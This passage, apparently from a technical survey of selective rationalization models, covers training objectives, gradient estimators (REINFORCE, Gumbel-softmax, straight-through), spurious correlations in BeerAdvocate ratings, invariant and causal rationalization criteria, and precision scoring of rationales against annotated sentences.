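The right-hand side is the expected log-likelihood. With the sign reversed, it takes the place of the expected prediction error in the 2016 cost. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) derives the same lower bound in its own notation. (Its printed formula adds the penalties to a quantity that training should maximize, which would reward long and scattered selections if the weights were positive. This is presumably a slip in the signs.)

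The gap between the two sides comes from variation in the encoder's predictions across masks. Suppose the generator gives two masks probability 0.5 each, and the encoder gives the true label probability 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. If the encoder gave the true label probability 0.5 with both masks, both sides would be −0.69.

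Maximizing the lower bound thus penalizes a generator whose masks work only on average. This suits rationales, since a user sees one mask and its words have to suffice by themselves. Squared error has the same effect. If two equally likely masks lead to predictions of 0.6 and 1.0 for a true rating of 0.8, the average prediction is correct, but the expected squared error is 0.04.

The squared error is a log-likelihood, up to constants, if ratings are normally distributed around the prediction with fixed variance. But ratings must lie between 0 and 1, and a normal distribution extends beyond that range. Bastings and colleagues mention the logit-normal distribution, which stays within the range, as the natural choice from this point of view, but they keep the squared error to stay close to the 2016 paper.

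The probabilistic interpretation explains only the first term of the cost. A label is generally easier to predict from more words, so the likelihood does not favor short rationales, and the penalties are still needed to keep them short.

### Penalty weights and the selection rate

Neither penalty includes a target length, so the designer picks λ₁, trains the model, checks the selection rate, and retrains with a different λ₁ if the rationales are too long or too short. Lei and colleagues tuned λ₁ this way so that their two generators would select similar amounts of text.

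The selection rate at a given λ₁ depends on how much the words improve the prediction. An encoder that receives no words can do no better than predict the average rating, so its error is at least the variance of the ratings. A rationale can't reduce the error by more than that variance. If the ratings for some aspect had a variance of only 0.006, selecting the 19-word span would always increase the total loss, because its penalty is 0.0069.

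Review length also matters because the penalty depends on the number of words selected, not the percentage. In a 290-word review, a single span containing 13% of the words incurs a penalty of about 0.0126, nearly twice as much as in a 145-word review, although it can't remove any more prediction error. Long reviews should therefore tend to get lower selection rates.

The weights also have to be chosen separately for each loss. For AskUbuntu questions, where the loss measures similarity between questions, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.008 to 0.015, at least 20 times as large as those for beer reviews.

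Jain and colleagues found the search for good weights laborious. They penalized the share of the text selected beyond a set length, and sampled 20 combinations of weights, with λ₁ between 0.01 and 1 and λ₂ equal to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. In many cases the model selected either the entire document or nothing. They also had to repeat the search for each new target length.

The contiguity penalty may be partly responsible. With the 2016 weights, selecting a first inner word raises the total penalty by 5λ₁, and dropping one inner word from a fully selected text raises it by 3λ₁. From a fully selected text, the penalty falls only when the generator drops at least five neighbouring inner words, or at least three from one end. This makes it hard for the generator to move away from selecting nothing or everything one word at a time. Some of the combinations that Jain and colleagues drew from gave contiguity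 much more relative weight. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 2, a switch adds as much to the penalty as selecting about 200 words, so filling any gap shorter than about 400 words lowers the penalty. The average document is shorter than that in four of their five datasets.

Bastings and colleagues replaced hand-set penalty weights with a target selection rate in 2019, but hand-set weights remain in use. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) penalizes the mean of the mask and the square of that mean, so the penalty does not depend on the length of the text. Under the squared term, each further word adds more to the penalty as the selection grows, five times as much at a selection rate of 50% as at 10%. The model produces a separate mask for each possible label. The weight on the squared term is 0.2 for the correct label and 0.05 for the others, for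 which nothing in the training signal encourages the model to select words.

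## Training with sampled masks

A mask either keeps or drops each word, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks. Even for a 30-word sentence, computing the expected cost exactly would require running the encoder more than a billion times.

When words are selected independently, the expected penalties can be calculated without sampling. The expected number of selected words is the sum of the selection probabilities, and the expected number of switches is a similar sum over neighbouring pairs. Bastings and colleagues later calculated their penalties this way. The expected prediction error has no such formula, because the encoder's output depends on the whole combination of selected words. Lei and colleagues note that more restrictive assumptions about the two networks might make the sum over all masks feasible, but they assume only that the generator can produce samples efficiently. They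 estimate the gradient of the entire cost, including the penalties, from a few sampled masks.

### Why backpropagation stops at the mask

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, starts from the loss and works backwards through the calculation. At each step it multiplies by a derivative, which measures how much that step's output changes when its input changes slightly.

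To sample a mask entry, a program can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and select the word if u is below the selection probability p. If p is 0.50 and u is 0.37, the mask entry is 1. Raising p to 0.51 leaves the entry at 1, so the derivative is zero. The derivative is zero everywhere except at p = u, where the entry jumps between 0 and 1 and no derivative exists. Backpropagation therefore carries no useful signal from the loss to the generator. It can still train the encoder, because the encoder's calculation comes after the mask.

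The expected cost, however, changes smoothly with p, because a word with p = 0.51 appears in slightly more of the masks than a word with p = 0.50. So the generator has a gradient, but finding it requires a different calculation.

### The generator's gradient

Let θ stand for the generator's parameters. For one text x with label y, the gradient of the expected cost is

∂/∂θ Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y)

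The cost of a given mask depends on the encoder but not on θ, so the derivative applies only to the probability:

= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂p(z | x)/∂θ

Sampling can't estimate this sum directly, because its terms are not weighted by the probabilities of the masks. Multiplying and dividing by p(z | x) supplies the weights:

= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · [∂p(z | x)/∂θ ÷ p(z | x)] · p(z | x)

The derivative of a logarithm is (log f)′ = f′/f, so the part in square brackets is the derivative of log p(z | x):

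= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ · p(z | x)

This is an average over the generator's own masks:

= E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ], with z drawn from the generator

Averaging the cost times ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ over a few masks drawn from the generator gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning that its expected value equals the exact gradient. This method is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call that derivative the score. In reinforcement learning it is known as REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.

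Let aₜ be a word's logit, so that pₜ = σ(aₜ) is the probability of selecting that word. If the generator selects each word independently, the score with respect to aₜ, which is the derivative of log p(z | x), is zₜ − pₜ. This equals 1 − pₜ if the mask selects the word and −pₜ if it doesn't. Backpropagation then passes the gradient from the logit to the rest of the generator.

In the review "murky brown but lovely smell", the word "lovely" had a selection probability of 0.90. The mask that selects "lovely smell" had an objective value of 0.0028, so the gradient for the logit of "lovely" is 0.0028 × 0.10, or about 0.0003. The mask that selects only "smell" had an objective value of 0.0409, so the gradient is 0.0409 × (−0.90), or about −0.037. Training moves against the gradient, so the first mask lowers the logit slightly and the second raises it by over a hundred times as much. The generator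 therefore learns to select "lovely" mainly from the occasional samples that omit it.

The estimator evaluates the cost function but never differentiates it with respect to the mask. The cost function can therefore include counts of selected words and of switches between selected and unselected words, and the encoder can skip unselected words entirely.

### The encoder's gradient and the name "doubly stochastic"

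The encoder's gradient is simpler. Let φ stand for the encoder's parameters. The mask probabilities don't depend on φ, so the derivative applies only to the cost:

∂/∂φ Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y) = E[∂cost(z, x, y)/∂φ]

The gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters φ is already an average over the generator's masks. For each sampled mask, the program runs the encoder on the selected words and backpropagates the prediction error. The penalties don't contribute to this gradient because they don't depend on φ.

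Lei and colleagues call the result a doubly stochastic gradient because it involves two kinds of random sampling. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training texts instead of the whole collection. Here, masks are also sampled at random for each text in the batch. Averaging over the batch reduces the noise from both kinds of sampling.

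### Variance in a one-word example

Suppose a text has a single word, which the generator selects with probability p = 0.5. The cost is 0.02 if it selects the word and 0.10 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is 0.02p + 0.10(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to p is −0.08. The derivative of p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The exact gradient of the expected cost with respect to the logit is therefore −0.08 × 0.25 = −0.02, so training should raise the logit.

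The score-function estimator never produces −0.02 from a single sample:

| Draw | Cost | Score | Estimate | Estimate with baseline 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selected | 0.02 | +0.5 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| not selected | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| average | 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The average gradient estimate is correct, but half of the samples have the wrong sign. Every cost is positive, so each update lowers the probability of whatever the generator just drew, even when it selects the word, which is the better choice. Training makes progress only because the updates are larger after draws with a higher cost.

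The variance of the estimates measures their spread around their average. Here it is 0.0009, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03, one and a half times the size of the gradient. Training would have to average 225 samples to get an estimate whose standard deviation is a tenth of the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline, a fixed number, from the cost before multiplying by the score can help a great deal. With a baseline of 0.06, a selected word has a relative cost of −0.04 and an unselected word one of +0.04, and both samples give −0.02. The baseline adds no bias because the score averages to zero, as *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) proves in general. In the example, scores of +0.5 and −0.5 are equally likely, so subtracting 0.06 times the score leaves the average unchanged.

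The example is unusually favorable to baselines because the average cost, 0.06, is also the best possible baseline. If the selection probability is 0.1, the average cost is 0.092 but the best baseline is 0.028, so subtracting the average more than doubles the standard deviation, from 0.0084 to 0.0192. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a simple baseline is not optimal and does not guarantee lower variance.

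Longer texts add noise that a fixed baseline can't remove. The estimator multiplies each word's score by the cost of the whole mask, so the estimate for each word also depends on which other words are selected. Suppose the text has 144 more words, each selected with probability 0.5 and each adding 0.01 to the cost when selected. Even with the best baseline, the standard deviation of the estimate for the first word is again 0.03. The noise shrinks as the generator becomes more certain about the other words, so it is likely to be worst early in training.

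Lei and colleagues derive their estimator without a baseline. In their discussion, they suggest that variance reduction might make training more stable. They also suggest further constraining the generator's output, which would leave fewer masks to explore.

### How quickly the 2016 models learned

The 2016 paper's learning curves for the smell rating track the value of the training objective on held-out development reviews and the precision of the rationales. Precision is the percentage of selected words in sentences annotated as being about smell. Both generators had low precision in the early epochs (passes through the training data). Precision became high after a few epochs of what Lei and colleagues describe as exploration. The recurrent generator generally learned faster, but the independent one ended up with similar results.

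Joint training can be expected to start slowly. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call it a "chicken and egg" problem, since the generator needs a competent encoder to learn which words are useful, and the encoder needs useful words to become competent. Early in training, differences in the cost function between masks reflect the encoder's lack of training as much as the words themselves.

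The 2016 paper doesn't explain why the recurrent generator was faster. It may have been faster because it could sample whole phrases early in training. An independent generator that selects each word in a 145-word review with probability 0.5 switches between selected and unselected words 72 times on average. The difference matters less once both generators' selection probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which would fit their similar final results. But the curves cover only one aspect, so they are modest evidence about the two generators in general.

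### A comparison on film reviews

In 2019, Bastings and colleagues compared a sampled binary mask trained with REINFORCE to a differentiable alternative. The alternative also starts from a random draw, but it computes the mask entry from that draw using a function that has a useful derivative wherever the entry lies between 0 and 1. The function stretches its values slightly beyond that range and then clips them back to it, so many entries are exactly 0 or 1.

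The task was to assign sentences from film reviews to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. With around 40% of the text selected, the test accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sampled binary mask | 42.22% |
| Differentiable mask | 45.84% |
| Full text | 47.4% (± 0.8) |

The differentiable mask thus recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the binary mask lost relative to the full text. Bastings and colleagues say their model reaches full-text performance at this selection rate. That claim fits their validation results better than these test results, where the model is still about 1.6 points below full-text accuracy.

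These results come from small LSTM networks with fixed word vectors, so they don't show how either method would perform with a current language model. They also don't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because the differentiable model could use fractional mask entries and its training adjusted the penalty weight automatically to reach a target selection rate. Bastings and colleagues tried the same adjustment with the binary mask, but training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. Guerreiro and Martins (2021) retrained both kinds of model in *SPECTRA* and also found the differentiable one much easier to tune. They suspect that its control over length and its lower-variance gradients both contributed.

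### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators

Most later systems replace the score-function estimator with one that backpropagates through the mask. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced the most common choice. For a single mask entry, it computes σ((a + g)/τ), where a is the logit, g is random noise and τ is the temperature. The result is a fraction that changes smoothly with the logit, so backpropagation works. If a + g is 0.5, lowering the temperature from 5 to 0.1 raises the result from 0.52 to 0.99.

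The gradient is then unbiased for the loss computed with fractional masks but biased for the loss computed with binary masks, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains. Lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias but increase the variance, so Dai and Goebel start at a temperature of 5 and gradually lower it to 0.1.

A straight-through estimator gives the encoder a mask of zeros and ones, but backpropagates as if the step that produced them had a derivative of 1. Dai and Goebel combine this with Gumbel-softmax. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes straight-through estimators as biased but lower in variance than those based on REINFORCE. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), they are not known to be unbiased for any gradient, even that of a relaxed cost. In the one-word example, the exact gradient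 depends on the difference between the costs at 0 and 1, but a straight-through estimator uses the slope of the cost at whichever of the two it drew. If the cost is flat near both ends and falls steeply in between, the estimate is close to zero instead of −0.02.

Estimators with lower variance in theory have not always given better results. Guerreiro and Martins trained the 2016 design five times on each of five datasets, using the plain estimator, the same estimator with a moving average of past losses as its baseline, and Gumbel-softmax. At test time they kept a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring words. The table gives the mean and range over the five runs. For beer, the score is mean squared error, so lower is better. For the other datasets, it is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

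| Dataset | Plain estimator | With baseline | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, two classes | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |
| News topics | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) |
| Full film reviews | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.82 (0.72–0.88) | 0.74 (0.71–0.78) |
| Hotel location | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
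| Beer appearance (error) | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) | 0.019 (0.017–0.020) | 0.026 (0.018–0.041) |

The baseline helped slightly on film-review sentences and hurt on hotel reviews. Gumbel-softmax was clearly better on hotel reviews and worse on everything else. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the models by hand and found all three variants prone to selecting either everything or nothing, so these results don't refute the argument about variance, and other settings might well change the ranking. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, for example, adopted the Gumbel method for "fast and stable convergence". But on beer reviews, the data Lei and colleagues designed their model for, the plain estimator roughly matched the 0.019 error of a model that used the full text.

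## Beer reviews with correlated ratings

Lei and colleagues tested their model mainly on reviews from BeerAdvocate, which McAuley and colleagues collected in 2012. The collection has about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. Reviewers rated each beer's appearance, smell, taste and palate (how it feels in the mouth) and gave an overall rating, all from 0 to 5 stars. Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and used them as the only training labels. In 994 reviews, each sentence is also labeled with the aspect or aspects it discusses, and they kept these labels for testing.

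People who like a beer tend to rate everything about it highly. Words about its taste can therefore predict its smell rating, and training a model only on ratings does little to stop it from using them.

### Prediction error with and without selection

Before training the two networks together, Lei and colleagues trained the encoder alone on full reviews and compared it with a support vector machine (SVM) whose features were single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The last column below gives the error in stars, which is five times the square root of the mean squared error.

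| Model | Reviews used | Mean squared error | Typical error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 260,000 | 0.0154 | 0.62 |
| SVM | 1,580,000 | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 260,000 | 0.0094 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent convolutional unit | 260,000 | 0.0087 | 0.47 |

Both recurrent networks did better when trained on 260,000 reviews than the SVM trained on six times as many. But the 2016 paper doesn't give the variance of the ratings, so it is hard to say how much any of these models improves on always predicting the average.

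Lei and colleagues trained the joint model, with the recurrent generator, on 220,000 reviews to predict all aspects at once. They varied λ₁ and λ₂ to get different selection rates and plotted test error against the percentage of text selected. The error came close to that of the best full-text encoder even when the model selected few words.

This is good evidence that a short selection can replace the review for this task, but the correlation between ratings probably helped. If the ratings were unrelated, the single mask for each review would have to select some words about each aspect. Because the ratings are correlated, a general remark such as "a good brew still", from one of the paper's example reviews, can help predict all of them.

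### From star ratings to two classes

The 2016 task was regression, so the model predicted a number and the loss depended on how far off it was. Later papers mostly turned it into classification. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) divided the appearance ratings at 0.6, or three stars, to make two balanced classes. *Invariant Rationalization* counted ratings up to 0.4 as negative and ratings above 0.6 as positive, and left out the reviews in between. The classification sets in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) have 70,005 training reviews for appearance, 61,555 for smell and 61,244 for palate, averaging about 127 words. They keep the same 994 annotated reviews.

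Classification discards much of the information in the ratings. A beer with 3.5 stars and one with 5 stars get the same label, so the predictor (the later name for the encoder) only needs to determine whether the opinion is positive or negative. Accuracy on this task can't be compared with the squared errors reported in 2016.

The change may also affect which failures occur. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that regression usually gives the generator more feedback, so the two networks are less likely to settle on a code in which the choice of words signals the label. A failure on the two-class data therefore raises a concern about the 2016 design, but it doesn't show that the 2016 experiments had the same problem.

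### Predicting one rating from another

Across all pairs of ratings, including the overall rating, the correlation averages 63.5%. The highest is 79.1%, between taste and overall. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one rating that a linear prediction from the other explains. That gives 0.635² ≈ 40% for a pair with the average correlation and 0.791² ≈ 63% for taste and overall. (The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so the mean share over all pairs is 40% or more.)

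This is enough for the generator to reduce its loss by selecting words about the wrong aspect. Suppose the smell ratings have a variance of 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.7 stars. Words that reveal the exact palate rating would then lower the expected squared error for smell by about 0.008. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 2λ₁, selecting a single span of 19 words adds a penalty of 0.0069. In a review that never describes the smell, the generator would therefore lower its total loss by selecting a 19-word passage about palate.

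If the review describes the smell, those words should predict the smell rating better than the palate words do. But the generator learns by sampling masks, and early in training it may select the palate words first. These words lower the loss, and as the encoder learns to use them, the generator is rewarded more for selecting them.

Researchers call such a relationship a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature predicts the label without being what the label is about. A rationale made of spurious features can still be faithful and expose the model's fault, as "Posting" did for the newsgroup classifier. The remedies below therefore try to change what the model relies on, and they are of little use for finding out what an existing model relies on.

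### Choosing reviews whose ratings disagree

Lei and colleagues removed much of the correlation from the data before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four. They then selected reviews, starting with those that had the largest prediction errors, until the correlation within the subset rose sharply.

Suppose the other ratings predict 3.9 stars for smell. If a review gives smell 4 stars, the prediction error is 0.1 and the review probably stays out of the subset. If it gives smell 2 stars, the error is 1.9 and the review goes in. A model that relied on the second review's words about taste would guess far too high a rating for smell, so training on such reviews favors words about smell.

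This produced a subset of about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, with 10,000 used as the development set. Lei and colleagues used the subsets for appearance, smell and palate, but left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%.

A simplified calculation suggests why taste was harder. If two normally distributed ratings have a correlation of 0.635 and one is used to predict the other, the correlation is about 0.33 among the 5.4% of reviews with the largest errors, which is about the share that 85,000 reviews make up. Within that subset, each rating explains only about 11% of the variance in the other. A starting correlation of 0.791 falls only to about 0.48. The actual procedure used four predictors and bounded ratings, so these figures are a rough guide.

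The filtering discards about 95% of the reviews and requires ratings for the other aspects, which most text collections don't have. The remaining reviews are also unusual. In the calculation, the variance of the target rating more than triples, so prediction errors on such a subset aren't comparable with the 0.0087 that the encoder reached on the wider data. Success on these subsets doesn't show what the model would select if trained on ordinary reviews.

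### Comparing environments

Jaakkola and three new co-authors addressed that question in *Invariant Rationalization*. They describe the usual training criterion as maximizing mutual information, which measures how much the selected words reduce uncertainty about the label.

In one example of how selecting rationales by mutual information can fail, the smell description is positive half the time, and the smell label agrees with it 90% of the time. The remark about the beer overall also agrees with the label 90% of the time. The palate remark matches the smell description and the overall remark when those two agree, and is random when they don't. Each of the three then predicts the label with 90% accuracy, so mutual information does not favor the smell description.

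The paper solves this by comparing environments, which are parts of the data with different mixes of reviews, such as reviews of different brands. In a second environment, 60% of the smell descriptions are positive. After a positive smell description, the probability of a positive label is still 0.90. After a positive overall remark it rises to 0.926, and after a positive palate remark to 0.912. Only the smell description keeps the same relationship with the label in both environments.

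To exploit this, the model has two predictors that receive the same selected words. One of them also receives the identity of the environment. If that extra information improves the prediction, the relationship between the words and the label must differ between environments. The generator therefore minimizes

L₁ + λ · h(L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, L₂ is the loss of the predictor with it, λ is a weight and h is an increasing function.

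For the beer reviews, the paper built its environments with nearly the same regression as in 2016, leaving the overall rating out of the predictors. One training environment had 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the smallest errors, and the other had 5,000 from the next quarter. Lei and colleagues had filtered out this kind of review, whereas here the model trained on it.

The table gives both scores as percentages, for selections of 20 words. The recall used to compute F1 is the share of the annotated words that the model selects.

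| Aspect | F1, 2016 design | F1, invariant model | Validation accuracy, 2016 design | Validation accuracy, invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 53.5 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| Smell | 34.3 | 42.6 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 48.0 | 77.1 | 80.5 |

On appearance, the 2016 design selected largely the wrong words but was only 3.6 points less accurate, so the problem would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone. The gains depend on the length of the rationale, however. With 10 words, F1 for palate rose only from 21.4 to 24.9.

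Another test in the paper used film reviews with a spurious feature, an added comma or full stop that matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test data, it matched 10% and 30% of the time. The 2016 design selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of the test reviews and reached 72.25% accuracy. The invariant model never selected it and reached 87.05%. This test suits the invariant method unusually well because the environments differ in exactly the correlation the model has to ignore.

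### Objections to choosing environments

Outside such a test, somebody has to choose the environments, and *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) objects that there is no principled guidance for doing so. In its public beer data, each review has a score for only one aspect, so the regression can't be run directly. To compare methods anyway, the paper trained a model for each aspect, used the predictions to fill in the missing scores, and then formed the environments. If the invariant model does poorly in that comparison, the filled-in scores could be the cause.

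Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object more generally, in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, that dividing the data usefully requires prior knowledge of the spurious features, and that each division can address only a limited set of them. They cite a theoretical argument from 2022 that finding a division that removes all spurious features is nearly impossible. The beer experiment seems vulnerable to this objection because its environments came from the ratings whose correlation caused the problem.

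*Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) avoids environments by having the model find several concepts in a review at once. It trained the model to find ten concepts using only overall ratings, then kept five and matched them by hand to the beer aspects. It reports better agreement with the annotations than the 2016 design for every aspect, but a smaller advantage over the invariant model when each concept was limited to 10 words. Because the matching is done by hand, a person still has to know which aspects to look for.

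### Making the remaining text irrelevant

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed looking at the words the generator leaves out. Their example starts with a hidden cause, such as whether the beer comes from a good brand. The taste description and the smell description each agree with the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell label agrees with the smell description 90% of the time. The taste description then predicts the smell description with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the smell label with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

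Maximizing mutual information would give the right answer in this example, unlike in the one with the three equally good remarks. The smell description provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label and the taste description about 0.20. But training could settle on the taste words before it finds the more informative smell words.

Once the smell description is known, the taste description adds nothing about the label. Liu and colleagues therefore train the generator to select words that make the rest of the review irrelevant to the label once those words are known, a criterion they call minimum conditional dependence. They measure the dependence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the label's probability distribution given the full text differs from its distribution given the rationale.

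They present this as an alternative to maximizing mutual information, but with exact probabilities the two have the same optimum. Write D for the divergence, I for mutual information and r for the rationale. Averaged over the data,

E[D(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | r))] = I(y; x) − I(y; r)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the selection, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the mutual information between the rationale and the label. Any advantage must therefore come from how the model is trained.

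A single predictor learns from both full reviews and rationales, and the generator is trained to match the prediction from the full text instead of the label. This objective is close to the 2016 definition of sufficiency, enc(gen(x)) ≈ enc(x), which Lei and colleagues stated but left out of their cost function.

The causal argument also depends on the label having no effect on the text. Liu and colleagues consider this valid for most applications and describe annotators who read the comments on smell and then assign the smell label. But BeerAdvocate's ratings come from the reviewers, who were judging the beer itself. *Invariant Rationalization* assumes, for instance, that the smell score influences the overall remark. If so, the overall remark stays informative after the model has selected the smell description, and the criterion would favor selecting both.

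On the original correlated reviews, the new training reached F1 scores of 63.9 for appearance, 65.8 for smell and 53.1 for palate, at a selection rate of about 10%. The best competing methods in the comparison reached 54.6, 52.1 and 42.3. On the de-correlated appearance reviews, a method designed to prevent selection codes scored slightly higher with the same kind of network, at 82.8 against 80.1. These results fit the idea that the new training helps most when the ratings are correlated.

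### Selecting what the remaining text can't replace

A year later, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the model removes the rationale, in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (MMI stands for maximum mutual information). They criticize methods that add a penalty for spurious features to the usual loss. If the penalty is too small, the model still favors spurious words over uninformative ones, but a penalty that is too large obscures the difference between uninformative words and the right ones.

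Their generator instead maximizes the divergence between the label's distribution given the full text and its distribution given the text without the rationale. In the example with the hidden brand, deleting the taste description leaves the label's distribution unchanged because the smell description is still there. Deleting an irrelevant word also leaves it unchanged, while deleting the smell description produces a divergence of about 0.33 bits. The criterion therefore scores spurious words the same as irrelevant ones and needs no extra penalty for them.

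This criterion is a form of comprehensiveness, and it works poorly when a review repeats itself. If a reviewer writes "lovely smell" at the start and "great aroma" at the end, deleting either phrase alone may leave the label just as predictable. The generator then gets little reward for selecting only one of them.

A larger departure from the 2016 framework is that Liu and colleagues train the predictor on the full text and on the text left after removing the rationale, but never on the rationale itself. They say they want to explain how a text relates to its label, whatever model makes the prediction. The omission is reasonable for that purpose, but it gives up the 2016 arrangement, in which the encoder predicts from the selected words alone.

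At a selection rate of 10%, the new criterion raised F1 for palate to 63.5, from 53.1 with the same group's 2023 method. This was its largest gain; F1 for appearance rose from 63.9 to 65.7.

### How much depends on the baseline

The two papers report very different scores for the 2016 design. These are the F1 scores for appearance on the correlated reviews:

| Model | 10% selected | 20% selected | 30% selected |
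|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, as given in 2023 | 23.6 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| 2016 design, as given in 2024 | 60.0 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| Invariant model | 36.2 | 62.8 | 53.4 |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Criterion of 2024 | 65.7 | 84.1 | 73.5 |

Both papers report the same scores for the invariant model and for minimum conditional dependence, but their scores for the 2016 design differ. The 2023 paper took its scores for that design from earlier work. At a selection rate of 10%, minimum conditional dependence leads the 2016 design by 40.3 points with the 2023 figures and by 3.9 points with the 2024 figures.

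With the later figures, the 2016 design beats the invariant model in all nine beer comparisons in the 2024 paper. This suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the criterion. It doesn't show that the invariance constraint is useless, because the invariant model's scores also come from earlier work and nobody reran it.

The newer method's clearest advantage may be reliability. For smell at a selection rate of 10%, the 2016 design averaged 43.5 over five runs with a standard deviation of 21.7, so some runs must have scored very poorly. The 2024 criterion averaged 68.1 with a standard deviation of 1.9.

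### Correlations that training creates

Spurious correlations can also arise when the generator selects words. Liu and colleagues intended their 2023 criterion to deal with these as well as with correlations in the reviews themselves. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that joint training can create such correlations even in clean data. For example, full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews. But if the generator happens to select them mostly from positive ones, a predictor that receives only the selection learns to treat them as evidence of a positive label. Its feedback then encourages the generator to keep selecting them this way.

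To support the claim, Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accurate prediction. A predictor trained on these more or less random words reached about 95% accuracy on the smell labels. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same words. They conclude from the lower score that the words contained little real evidence.

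This experiment is less convincing than it looks, because the 95% is accuracy on the training data and the predictor did much worse on the validation reviews. Ten percent of a 127-word review is about 13 words, which may be enough for the predictor to recognize individual reviews and memorize their labels. Ordinary overfitting seems enough to explain the result, since nothing rewarded this generator for linking its choice of words to the label. The 58% may also understate the evidence in these fragments, because it comes from a predictor trained only on full reviews.

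In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues test the claim more directly by adding an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can select full stops from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 design.

Their remedy trains the predictor to give every class equal probability when it receives the attacker's words. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%, about the same as guessing.

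The attacker might also pick real evidence, such as a kind word in a negative review, which would make high success rates harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that the remedy does no serious harm in that case. If the generator selects "lovely" from every positive review and the attacker selects it from every negative one, the predictor receives the word equally often with the targets 1 and 0.5. Its best output is then 0.75, which is still positive.

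Adding the attacker to the 2016 design raised F1 in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. But Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments, reasoning that the number of settings compensates for this. The 2016 design varied considerably between runs in their 2024 paper, so the size of each gain is uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine settings.

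Other remedies from the same group change the feedback the generator gets. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* first trains a predictor on full reviews, freezes it, and uses it to check that the rationale still matches the review. The paper reports F1 gains of up to 8.6 points. Because this predictor never trains on rationales, it can't learn correlations that the generator creates, but it can still learn those already in the ratings. As a result, it might well treat praise for a beer's taste as evidence of a good smell.

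## Precision against annotated sentences

A model trained on smell ratings should select words about smell. To check this, Lei and colleagues used the 994 reviews with sentence labels and measured precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences annotated as being about the aspect:

precision = selected words inside the annotated sentences ÷ all selected words

Here is an invented review: "Pours a murky brown with a thin head. Lovely smell of caramel and toast. Tastes thin and a little sour." The annotators would label the second sentence as smell. If the model selects "lovely", "smell" and "sour", its precision is 67%, because two of the three words are in the smell sentence. Its recall is 33%, because it selected two of that sentence's six words. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 44%.

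If a program selected words at random, its average precision would equal the share of annotated words, here 30%. In the real reviews the share is lower. Few papers report it for each aspect, but it follows from a simple identity:

precision × selection rate = recall × annotated share

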